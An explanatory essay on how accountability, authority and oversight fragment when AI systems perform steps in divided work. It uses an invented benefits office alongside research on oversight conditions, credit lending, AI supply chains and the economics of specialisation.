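# Keeping people accountable when AI-mediated work is split into parts they cannot see whole

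## What it means to answer for one part of a process

Accountability in AI-mediated work concerns who explains and answers for an outcome when an AI system carries out some of the steps and several people carry out the rest. Here, an AI-mediated process is a sequence of steps in which an AI system produces, sorts, routes or decides something that people then act on. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions), gives benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as examples of decisions that organisations now automate, wholly or in part. Many people who work in such processes handle one step and see little of the others.

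In a hypothetical benefits office, a man applies for housing support and uploads his payslips. One program reads the payslips and records his income. A model that a supplier trained on past claims scores the claim, and a rule compares the score with a threshold that a manager chose two years ago. A language model drafts a refusal letter, and a queueing program assigns the draft to whichever clerk is free. The clerk, whose screen has never shown a score, checks the name, address and tone, and presses "send". The claim was valid, but the first program had mistaken a single back payment for a monthly wage. When the man rings the number on the letter and asks why the office turned him down, the clerk cannot tell him.

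The clerk's check is a fragment, meaning the part of a process that one worker carries out with whatever information reaches that worker. To survey the process, she would have to know its steps, its purpose and how her own step affects the result. She knows its purpose but very little about the other two.

### Accountability, felt responsibility, authority, liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can describe several different relations between the clerk and the letter. The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office, a professional body or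 a journalist.

He deliberately keeps the definition narrow. Publishing information does not count as accountability, since nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. Control is wider than accountability, because a manager can steer people with orders and incentives without asking them to explain themselves. Consequences have to be possible, but the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure but usually has to leave enforcement to others.

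By this test, the clerk has accountability relationships on several sides, but none of them covers the refusal. The caller can question her, but his judgement has no consequences for her. Her supervisor can discipline her, but asks only how many letters she sends in an hour. A tribunal could ask the right question, but would put it to the office rather than to her. A later paper by Bovens, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this kind of arrangement from accountability as a virtue, the quality people have in mind when they praise an official as accountable. The clerk may have plenty of that virtue, but it does not give the claimant anyone who can explain his refusal.

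Felt responsibility is a worker's sense that an outcome is partly their doing. It can exist without a forum, and oversight by several forums doesn't guarantee it.

Authority is the recognised power to make, change or stop a decision. The EDPS lists the belief that human operators have this power among the common false assumptions about automated decisions. One of its examples is the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Workers who formally have authority may also hesitate to use it, for fear that the system's recommendation will later prove correct.

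Legal liability determines who must pay or bear a penalty under the law. Bovens notes that courts often hold the organisation as a whole liable, so they don't have to find out which official did what. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, points out that one official can be more at fault than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation. The office could therefore pay the man his arrears without anyone in it having explained anything. The worst combination is accountability without authority, where the clerk has to justify what she could not change. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

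### Cause and knowledge

Whether it would be fair to blame the clerk is a moral question, and philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. In *Don't blame me*, a study of people supervising a simulated delivery drone, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) say that the supervisor must have caused or contributed to a crash, and must have understood why it was happening and how to prevent it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, states the second condition a little more broadly, saying that the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

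Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been available. The clerk's click meets this test, even though the queue was shared and the draft would have appeared on a colleague's screen if she had gone to lunch. The ordinary test asks whether the outcome would have happened without her act, and her click fails it because someone else would have sent the letter. Thompson rejects that excuse because it would also clear each of her colleagues, so that nobody would count as having sent the letter. She is therefore one cause among many, but nothing yet shows that she is an important one or that she could have got the man his money.

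Seeing only one part of a process does more to undermine the knowledge that responsibility requires. Ignorance excuses people unless it is deliberate or negligent, and the clerk could hardly be negligent about a score that her screen does not display. The manager who specified the screen does not have the same excuse. On Thompson's account, it is enough that he should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, even if he did not foresee the one on this particular payslip. The clerk can also lose her excuse over time. By the time a fifth caller has complained about a back payment, she knows something that the manager may not, and she becomes responsible for her own omission if she keeps quiet about it.

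Compulsion is rarer than people claim. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that someone else chose the options. Thompson advises stating which options were realistically open and judging the person on those. Similarly, he advises describing a bad outcome in terms of what someone failed to do. For example, "Nobody compared the recorded income with the payslip" identifies a check that somebody could have set up but didn't, which "A man lost his housing support" leaves out.

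### The problem of many hands

Because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He meant that assigning responsibility is hard in principle, so better record-keeping would not remove the problem. A complete log of a claim at the benefits office would list the supplier who trained the payslip reader, the manager who chose the threshold, the team that bought the letter generator and the clerk who pressed "send". Each did something fairly ordinary, and some will have left. Bovens describes the conduct of organisations as often an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

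According to Bovens, a forum that still wants someone to answer can proceed in four ways. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, which is quick but leaves open what any individual should have done. It can call the person at the top, who then takes the blame for things he or she may never have heard of. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, that approach would have treated a director who ordered secret accounts the same as a statistician who only processed data. Finally, it can judge each person on his or her own contribution, which is the fairest approach but takes the most work, because somebody has to reconstruct what each person did and knew.

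Thompson would go much further than organisations usually do in judging individuals' responsibility, but he admits that this has limits. After a large failure, the individuals' faults can add up to far less than the harm. He therefore proposes naming people in advance who must monitor the organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, where it is likely to fail. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame. He concedes the irony that this adds still more people to the process.

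Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The benefits office is probably closer to fragmentation, though it looks like a void to the claimant. The supplier can answer for the misread payslip, the manager for a threshold with no check behind it, and the clerk for any complaints she did not pass on. But the claimant was asking about the refusal, which all of these produced together, and nobody was in charge of how they combined.

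### Four conditions for effective oversight

Many organisations respond by appointing somebody to watch the system. Human oversight is assigned work in which a person monitors an AI system's operation or output and can intervene, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. What "effectively" demands is the subject of Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and conclude that a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

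- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The workplace has to supply a way of stopping or changing a decision that really does stop or change it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it. The workplace has to show workers what an output rests on and what each possible intervention will do.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. The workplace has to set hours, pace and variety that an ordinary person can stay alert through.
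- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce risks, with due regard to other interests. The workplace has to avoid rewarding people for letting bad outputs pass.

The first three together are what Sterz and colleagues mean by moral responsibility, so on their account effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an employer cannot make a clerk responsible by writing "human overseer" into her job description, because responsibility depends on whether she has the power, the knowledge and the self-control.

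Sterz and colleagues also warn about pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. If the clerk's screen has a "return" button but every draft she returns comes back the next morning with the same text, the button is a pseudo-option. If returning a draft works but takes ten minutes and sets her back on her hourly target, the option is real but unattractive. She has the causal power to intervene but may not intend to use it. Accountability can also discourage her from intervening. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a duty to explain oneself may sharpen attention, but a worker who must file a report after every override may decide to let a doubtful output stand.

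*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions to older research on what makes jobs satisfying. It links causal power to the sense that one's contribution is meaningful, and epistemic access to mastery of the work. It acknowledges that a designer cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but argues that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues reached this definition by argument, with no measured threshold behind it. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and do not try to settle how much of it a given setting needs. Divided work raises a more specific problem because the conditions describe one person. In the benefits office, a data analyst has the knowledge, the manager has the power, and the clerk has the attention and the good will. An auditor who checked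 the four conditions across the whole office would approve an arrangement in which nobody could have stopped the letter. The definition allows several people to share responsibility for a risk, but each of them must meet all four conditions.

### The older debate, and what AI adds to it

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) both makes the case for dividing work and worries about workers who see only their own step. In the chapter *Of the Division of Labor*, ten people who split pin-making between them make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, while an untrained person working alone could not have made twenty and perhaps not even one. Hundreds of pages later, Smith writes that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to exert his understanding, so he loses the habit and in time cannot judge even many of the ordinary duties of private life. Smith thought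 this would likely happen to most working people unless government took pains to prevent it. He offers this as observation, without the kind of evidence a modern reader would want.

Smith treated workers' ignorance as a side effect of monotonous work. Two centuries later, *The Degradation of Work* (Braverman, 1974) described it as something managers tried to produce. Braverman focused on Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" in the late nineteenth century. Taylor wanted managers to collect workers' unwritten knowledge, move as much brain work as possible into a planning department, and give each worker written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Braverman called the central principle the separation of conception from execution.

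Two of Braverman's remarks closely fit the benefits office. He insists that the same principle applies to mental work, which managers first separate from manual work and then subdivide. He also observes that lower supervisors often work as blindly as the people under them, so a clerk who asks her supervisor about a score may learn nothing. Braverman writes as a Marxist critic and relies heavily on Taylor's statements of his programme, which are better evidence of what Taylor wanted than of how fully employers adopted it.

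An AI-mediated process contains steps that no person performs, whereas a person carried out every operation in the pin factory, and somebody in the planning department of Taylor's machine shop knew why the instruction card read as it did. The EDPS notes that by the time an output reaches a worker, it often reflects a series of intermediate analyses and decisions made by the system. In the benefits office, the payslip reader classified the back payment as a wage, and no employee made that judgment. The supplier can describe how it trained the payslip reader, but there is no colleague who made the mistake and can explain the reasoning behind it.

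Speed limits how much people can check. Suppose the system drafts 2,400 letters a day and properly comparing a letter with its file takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 240 hours, or thirty eight-hour shifts, and this office has four clerks. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure, among other things, undermines oversight, and suggest letting the overseer slow the system's output. An office that bought the system to send more letters will not want to do that. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted it among the ironies of automation that people end up supervising a machine their employer installed because it was supposed to do the job better than they could.

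Software also does the routing. In Taylor's scheme, a planner assigned the tasks and a foreman supervised them. In the benefits office, the queueing program decides which person, if any, sees each claim and what appears on the screen beside it. Sterz and colleagues point out that a tool which screens out the obviously sound cases leaves reviewers fewer to look at, so they can understand each one better. This helps only to the extent that the tool picks the right cases. The EDPS cautions that automated systems are often poor at detecting cases they can't handle reliably, and that without an explicit mechanism for handing these over, they may carry on despite high uncertainty. The payslip reader recorded the wrong income without flagging any uncertainty, so the queueing program treated the claim as routine and sent it to a clerk who checks addresses. A benefits officer who knew what a back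 payment looks like might have caught the error. Whoever wrote the routing rule had as much to do with the refusal as the manager who chose the threshold.

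## Mapping who sees, who decides, who can stop it and who is blamed

A process map of the benefits office lists every step that a case goes through, whether a person or a machine carries it out. For each step, it records what information is available, what the worker or program decides, who can stop the case there and who has to answer for the result. The map includes the payslip reader, the threshold and the queueing program, whereas an organisation chart would show only the clerk, her supervisor and the manager.

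### The benefits office in figures

The office's figures are invented and stay the same from here on. It handles 10,000 claims a week. A program extracts income, rent and household details from the uploaded documents, and a correction clerk fixes the fields it marks as doubtful. A model then recommends refusing 2,000 claims, and 100 of those recommendations are wrong. This version of the office also employs eight reviewers, who must confirm each refusal before it goes out. Each reviewer checks 250 cases in 30 hours, or 7.2 minutes a case. A language model drafts the letters, a letter clerk sends them, and a phone agent explains them to anyone who calls.

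A reviewer therefore meets a wrong recommendation about once in twenty cases, or every 2.4 hours. She doesn't know which case it will be. A real office wouldn't know the weekly total either without measuring it.

### How to draw the map

An outside auditor could draw the map, or someone from the office with a few weeks to spare. Either way, it's best to start from real cases and leave the procedure manual until later.

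1. Choose finished cases by how they ended. Twenty is a reasonable start, with some ordinary refusals, some that a reviewer or tribunal overturned, and some where the claimant simply gave up. Add more until new cases stop adding new steps.
2. Begin with the letter and work back to the upload. Then go forward from the letter to the phone call, the complaint and any appeal.
3. Sit with the people who do each step and ask them to do it on the screen they normally use.
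4. Give every machine step its own row, including dull ones such as routing rules, and write down who is able to change it.
5. Fill in the columns, then show each row to the worker it describes and to the people on either side. If they disagree, record both versions.

The information column should contain only what a worker can realistically look at in the time available. If a reviewer could open the payslip in another program but almost never does, the map should show that. The last column should list both the forum and the topic.

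The "can stop" column can easily credit people with more control than they have. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the machine continue or halt it. In "endpoint action", the machine hands over once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction", the work passes back and forth, so the person's answers also affect later steps. With a route planner, these are accepting or rejecting one route, choosing from several, and helping to plan the journey from the start.

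Chiodo and colleagues count a request for human input as real only if different answers could lead to different outcomes, not counting the option to halt. A mapper can therefore ask each worker what would happen to a case if they answered differently. The worker's reply is worth checking on a test case, because a machine may ignore what people enter. They also argue that involving people at more points makes a process easier to explain but makes it harder to say who is responsible. This is a formal argument, and they did not measure the effect in workplaces.

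Better records can make an office's next map easier to draw. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, in which an organisation records suitable information throughout a decision process, including the steps people carry out.

### The written process and the real one

Rules about human oversight often assume that one person checks one machine's recommendation. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) began with this assumption in *Crediting Humans*, their study of consumer lending in Germany, but soon dropped it. They adapted a modelling method called ARBITER, which breaks a decision process into blocks and arranges them by function and organisation, so that people and software appear in the same diagram.

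The researchers built the diagram in three rounds. They started with desk research, which they used to draw a simple model with actors such as the consumer and the banker. After a roundtable with 13 experts, they added front-desk advisers, risk analysts, management and the audit team. They then held 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders, to fill gaps and correct assumptions.

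Software combines the bank's own data with a score from a credit agency, usually Schufa, and rates each loan application green, yellow or red. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the case goes to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) adds that front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority to decide green or red cases. Yet a credit risk expert insisted to the researchers that "people make the decisions". That seems fair for yellow cases, but much less so for green and red ones.

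Advisers handled some loans entirely outside the traffic-light system. One remembered parents on parental leave whose mortgage he would never have thought possible until a colleague suggested doing everything manually. Another described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software counted him as having no income. Züger and colleagues call this work special case handling, meaning that staff have the mandate to recognise a case the system can't deal with and treat it differently. They propose adding it to nine human roles that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors had described.

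Two of those nine roles also appear in the benefits office. Front-desk advisers play an interface role when they help customers enter their information correctly. Risk analysts play a resilience role, which originally meant stepping in when a system breaks down. Züger and colleagues extend it to cases that a working system hands over as uncertain. They also warn that applicants become humans in the loop when they apply online without help, because the result depends so much on what they enter. The benefits map therefore needs a row for the claimant, whose form may have had no box for explaining a back payment.

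Unwritten steps can hurt applicants too. One adviser described colleagues turning down a business because a borrower in that sector had once defaulted on a loan from the bank. Staff who used the scoring system every day sometimes called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. HIIG concludes that neither individuals nor institutions have a complete overview of the process.

The study relies on what experts said about lending. It did not follow individual loans through the banks or test whether the manual route led to better decisions. It is good evidence that such bypasses exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. The systems in the study follow fixed rules, and staff might find one based on machine learning even harder to understand.

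### Workers who answer for the machine's decisions

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied similar arrangements from the workers' side by interviewing 16 people in the United States who regularly used decision systems: six doctors, five bankers and loan officers, and five people they classed as management, from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where the person demonstrated the system. The researchers compared the cases by asking who issued the decision, who could influence or contest it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. A mapper can use the same questions to fill in the columns.

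In healthcare, AI assisted doctors by suggesting diagnoses or flagging possible abnormalities on scans. The doctors made the final decision and remained accountable for it. They wanted help checking the output. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when something about a scan, such as its slice thickness, might limit the software's performance. Experienced doctors preferred short signals, while trainees needed fuller reasons to learn from.

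In finance, AI was an arbiter. Underwriting software approved or denied a loan, and a banker had to tell the customer. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite answers and couldn't tell them why. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

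In the third group, AI acted as a manager, assigning shifts or stations or making recommendations that everyone was expected to follow. The recruiting director could depart from a recommendation, but said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." A crew member said that he and his colleagues followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check on them, then went back to doing what they wanted. A map based on the official schedule would not show that they did this. A supply chain analyst, who saw more of the operation, complained that people who ignored the system broke everything for everyone else.

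Workers can remain accountable for outcomes even when some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI system. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry. It was clearest among the bankers, who had to explain refusals they hadn't made and often couldn't fix.

For the benefits office, the difference between an assistant and a manager matters most. Lee and colleagues classified a recommendation system as a manager if the organisation expected workers to follow it and they had to justify departing from it. If the eight reviewers can confirm a refusal with one click but have to write a paragraph to override it, the model is closer to a manager than to the assistant it appears to be.

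Sixteen interviews can't establish how often any of this happens. Each role corresponded mostly to one sector, so the bankers' difficulties might come from the AI's role, from banking, or from both, and the researchers say they can't tell which. They interviewed no customers, system designers or organisational decision-makers. The last interviews in each sector revealed no new kinds of need, but each sector had only five or six interviewees. The study therefore supports asking its four questions in any workplace, but someone mapping a workplace shouldn't assume that every system will fit one of its three roles.

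### Filling in the map

The finished map of the invented office might look like this.

| Step | Information available | Decides | Can stop | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Own documents, later the letter | What to upload | Can withdraw or appeal | Truth of the claim, to the office |
| Payslip reader (program) | Uploaded documents | Recorded income, and which fields are doubtful | Only by flagging a field | No one at the office answers for it |
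| Correction clerk | Doubtful fields and the matching document | Value of those fields | Nothing beyond the field | Fields per hour, to a supervisor |
| Model and threshold | Extracted fields | Which claims to recommend for refusal | Service manager can change or suspend it | Manager answers for the backlog, to the head of the office |
| Reviewer | Fields and recommendation; payslip in another program | Whether to confirm the refusal | Any refusal, with a written reason | 250 cases a week, and errors found on appeal, to a team leader |
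| Letter clerk | Draft, name and address | Small changes of wording | Letters with a wrong name or address | Letters sent, to a supervisor |
| Phone agent | Letter and the status "refused" | Nothing about the claim | Nothing; can post an appeal form | The refusal, to the caller; call length, to a supervisor |

Reading across the rows is the quickest way to find people who answer for things they can't change. The phone agent has to explain the refusal but decides nothing and can stop nothing, much like the bankers in Lee and colleagues' study. The reviewer's position looks better, because she can stop any refusal and has to answer for some of her mistakes.

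Tracing the misread payslip shows the problem with the reviewer's row. The program didn't mark the income field as doubtful, so the correction clerk never saw it. The reviewer then saw an income above the limit and a matching recommendation to refuse. The payslip would have shown her the mistake, but it was in another program, and the people who can stop a refusal don't normally see the document that would show it is wrong.

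Reading down the last column shows that nobody answers for the proportion of recommendations that are wrong. The reviewers answer for individual errors, and only if the claimant appeals, while the manager answers for the backlog. Over a year the model could produce 5,200 wrong recommendations without anyone having to explain the total. The phone agent may hear about back payments several times a week and have no way of telling the manager.

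The map also helps to compare repairs. The office could put the payslip on the reviewer's screen. If reading it took two minutes per case, 2,000 cases would add about 67 hours a week to the 240 that the reviewers already work. Or the office could let the phone agent send a claim back for a second review. That would probably take less staff time, but it would help only claimants who rang, and only after a refusal. For either repair, the mapper can run the same payslip through the new process and see whether anyone stops the error.

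### Beyond the office

The row for the payslip reader leads to the supplier, and probably to other companies the supplier relies on. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that several organisations are now commonly involved in producing, deploying and using an AI system, with data passing between them. In one of their examples, companies sell universities exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. Similarly, the benefits office might have bought a payslip reader built on another company's text recognition, which runs on a third company's servers. The supplier may also have trained the reader on payslips labelled by workers who never learned who the client was.

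Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can't see along its supply chain. An organisation usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but often little beyond that. The provider of a general service may not know that anyone uses it to decide benefit claims, and the benefits office may not know how the provider trained or tested it. So in many cases nobody knows enough about both the technology and its use to assess the risks. Faults can still pass down the chain, and customers may notice only when something behaves oddly.

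These chains also change: a provider can update a model or withdraw a service, and one component's output can determine which component receives the data next. The map therefore needs a date, and someone should revise the affected rows after an update. The office may have little influence over these changes because it depends on a large provider far more than the provider depends on it. Data protection law will probably still treat the office as the party in charge.

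Cobbe and colleagues analyse how these chains work but offer no tested remedy. They suggest tracking data flows and requiring companies to disclose their arrangements, though they expect the horizon to be hard to overcome. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have still done relatively little to document the relationships between the organisations involved.

Asking suppliers about known risks will not uncover every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation using the system. The supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several components work together. A payslip reader that occasionally mistakes a back payment for a wage might do little harm in an archive. When combined with the office's income threshold,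 the same mistake stops someone's housing support. The supplier could answer every question honestly and still not mention this, which is another reason to follow real cases.

People further up the chain may also think the problem belongs to somebody else. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for a gun barrel. Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for the framework he used and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. Even a technical lead whose company sold directly to defence clients was glad of programme managers as a buffer between the engineers and the users.

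Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a developer can use one without knowing how it works inside. This makes large systems manageable, but it becomes a problem when developers treat the people affected as another part whose details they needn't know. It's hard to say how much modularity itself causes these attitudes, since the same developers also described pressure to grow and keep customers, and some said nobody had given them time for ethical questions.

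Some of them did want to know where their software ended up. One engineer looked at the videos for a client's "object tracking" project and realised that the system would monitor garment workers, including when they took a break. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. She may have been the only person on the team to have looked at the footage, and Widder and Nafus think this may have made the harm clearer to her than to her colleagues.

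They describe three ways forward. Developers could keep modularity and pass along a model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits, to which each company adds what it knows. Companies could strengthen their ties with one another, with customers routinely questioning suppliers and writing obligations into contracts. Or developers could reject modularity and build each system with the people who will use it. One healthcare project that did this held weekly meetings for 19 months while developing a patient intake form.

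For a benefits office that has already bought its software, stronger connections are the most realistic choice. The supplier gets its own row with the same columns. The contract can require the supplier to say what kinds of payslip it tested, whom the office should tell about a repeated error, and who can correct the error and how quickly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that without records along the chain, it becomes hard to find the party that can put things right, and each participant can plausibly blame another. If the supplier won't answer, the mapper should write "unknown" in the cell and add the name of the person at the office who can stop using the product.

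## Deciding how finely to divide the work

The benefits office could change where most steps in its process begin and end. It could divide the work of refusing a claim into even smaller steps, give the whole claim to one officer, or keep the current steps and name one person to look after each claim. The choice depends on what dividing the work saves, what gets lost between the steps, and whether anyone can still answer for the result.

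### The case for small parts

People usually gain more from time spent on a skill when they concentrate on a narrow range of work. Becker and Murphy (1992) base their economic theory of specialisation on this in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. A surgeon operates better than a doctor who operates only occasionally, partly because she gets more practice and partly because she has more reason to study surgery. At the benefits office, an officer who handles only self-employed claimants will soon recognise the kinds of accounts that a generalist sees twice a year.

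Small parts also cost less to staff. The office can teach someone in a morning to check names and addresses. An officer who handles whole claims has to know the income rules, the rent rules and the appeals procedure, and the office pays for that knowledge even while she is correcting a postcode. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* with three tasks that require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Pay per unit of time is proportional to the total skill a job requires. Three specialists therefore cost (3 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 2) = 9. One worker who does all three tasks needs a skill level of 6 for 5 units of time, which costs 6 × 5 = 30.

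Dividing the work can also make decisions more consistent. The German bank staff who turned down a business because of one old default in its sector could do so because they saw what the business was. A clerk who sees only an income field can't judge applicants by their trade. Small parts also protect privacy because each person sees less, and the letter clerk has no need to read anyone's bank statements. Division can also separate approving a claim from changing the account that receives the money, since one officer shouldn't be able to do both.

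Large organisations have long worked without anyone seeing the whole. Becker and Murphy note that even a pencil takes many firms to make, and they quote the economist Friedrich Hayek on the problem of using knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality". Probably no more than 15 per cent of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, compared with over 75 per cent of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote. Anyone who objects to dividing work at all has to explain why patients would be better off if doctors went back to being generalists.

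This argument is strong when the fragments take skill. In Becker and Murphy's model, larger teams produce more per person only if time spent learning a task makes people better at it. A liver specialist keeps learning for decades, but the letter clerk can learn most of her step in a morning. Narrowing her job doesn't make her an expert, though it does save on wages and protect privacy.

### Where the gains run out

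Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limited how far people could divide their work. Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists more often sets the limit. They write the net output of each team member as

y = B(H, n) − C(n),

where n is the number of people in the team, H is the general knowledge available, B is the benefit of specialising and C is the cost of coordination, both per member. B and C both rise as the team grows. It pays to add a specialist as long as this raises B by more than C, and the best team size is where the two increases are equal. Suppose a fifth specialist would let each worker finish six more claims a week but cost each of them four claims' worth of time in queries and corrections. The office should add the fifth. If a sixth would bring four claims and cost five, it should stop at five.

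Dividing work among more specialists makes it harder to coordinate. People have more reason to slack when they receive a smaller share of what the team produces, and anyone whose part is indispensable can demand more from the others by threatening to withhold it. The chance that someone passes on misleading information also grows with the number of specialists. Enforceable contracts and trust between workers reduce these problems.

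Becker and Murphy's example of children's doctors fits the benefits office well. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists to find out. Specialising makes more sense for liver disease or cancer, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat. Like the parents, a claimant with a refusal letter doesn't know whether the mistake is in the payslip, the threshold or the letter, so he can't know which department to ring.

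An office should divide work where the parts depend least on each other. Historians similarly save effort by specialising in long, fairly self-contained periods, because if each studied only a few years, they would constantly need one another's findings. In an office, checking an address depends on almost nothing else in the claim, so it can be done separately. But deciding whether a large payment is a wage or arrears may require the payslip, the employment dates and last year's claim, so one person should handle all three.

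The position of a boundary can greatly affect cost. In Demirer and colleagues' three-task example, suppose handing over after the first task takes 3 units of time, while handing over after the second takes only 0.5. Three specialists now cost 18.5, joining the last two tasks costs 24, and giving everything to one worker still costs 30. The cheapest arrangement, at 18, joins the first two tasks and leaves the third separate, which removes the slower handoff and keeps the quicker one.

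In this example, a handoff only takes up time. If it also loses facts, the office should add the cost of the resulting mistakes. The single worker becomes the better choice once mistakes at the remaining handoff cost more than 12 units. An office may never calculate this, because the claimant bears much of the cost. Becker and Murphy assume that teams maximise income per member, and the office's income doesn't fall when a man loses his housing support and doesn't appeal. An office that looks only at its own budget will therefore tend to divide the work too finely.

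### When several people produce one result

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyses free riding, one of these coordination costs, more closely. The problem arises when team members can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, his lecture notes on Holmstrom's theorem.

Suppose four people handle a claim and share equally in whatever the office gains from getting it right. An extra hour of care by any one of them would gain the office £80. She would give up a free hour for anything over £30, so the hour is worth spending overall. But her share of the £80 is only £20, so she doesn't work the extra hour.

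Dividing the gain differently doesn't solve this. A worker with a share s of the gain stops adding effort when s times the extra gain equals the extra cost to her. She makes the best effort for the team only if s equals 1, so that she receives the full value of what she adds. Everyone on the team would need a share of 1, but the shares can't add up to more than 1. Holmstrom's solution is a principal, someone outside the team who doesn't have to pay out everything the team produces. The principal might promise each of the four workers £40 if the claim is right and keep the money if it isn't. If one worker's hour would determine whether the claim is right, she now has £40 to gain and stays. But three careful workers lose their bonus when the fourth is careless.

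*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* provides some evidence that this matters in practice, using the payroll records of a copper mine that paid production bonuses to teams. The mine made less profit under the bonus system than it could have made if it had known everything about its workers. Incentives and free riding within teams accounted for two-thirds of that shortfall, and the form of the contract accounted for the rest. These figures are estimates from a model fitted to the payroll records, and the two-thirds doesn't separate free riding from the other incentive problems.

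Clerks on fixed salaries don't share in profits, and many care about claimants anyway, so the theory applies to them only loosely. It also doesn't cover whether sharing a decision makes people feel less guilty about it, which psychologists have studied in experiments on delegation. But it does identify when division hides effort. If pins come out blunt, the foreman knows whom to ask, because one man sharpens them. Fine division can make it easier to hold people to account, but only if somebody can inspect each part separately. The refusal letter shows only the combined result, so the office would have to keep the recorded income, the payslip and the reviewer's reason for confirming it.

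Measuring each part separately can also leave problems unreported. A letter clerk whose supervisor counts only letters per hour has no reason to mention that three of today's letters look wrong. Holding her and the reviewers jointly accountable for successful appeals would give her a reason, but it would also expose her to their mistakes. A mix of individual and joint accountability is probably best.

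### Chains of AI steps

AI changes how much effort it takes to pass work from one step to the next, because software can pass work to other software without a person in between. Demirer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of step. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person reviews the output. In an automated step, the output goes straight to the next AI step. A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. In their example, a data scientist defines a question and has AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report. The data scientist checks only the report before presenting it.

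If reviewing the last step takes time t, and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time for the chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Suppose an AI does three steps, each of which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and each review takes six minutes. Reviewing every step, and repeating any that fails, takes 3 × 6 / 0.9 = 20 minutes of review on average. If the steps are chained, one review covers all three, and the worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. This takes an average of 6 / 0.729, or about 8.2 minutes of review. A firm may therefore give the AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid another review.

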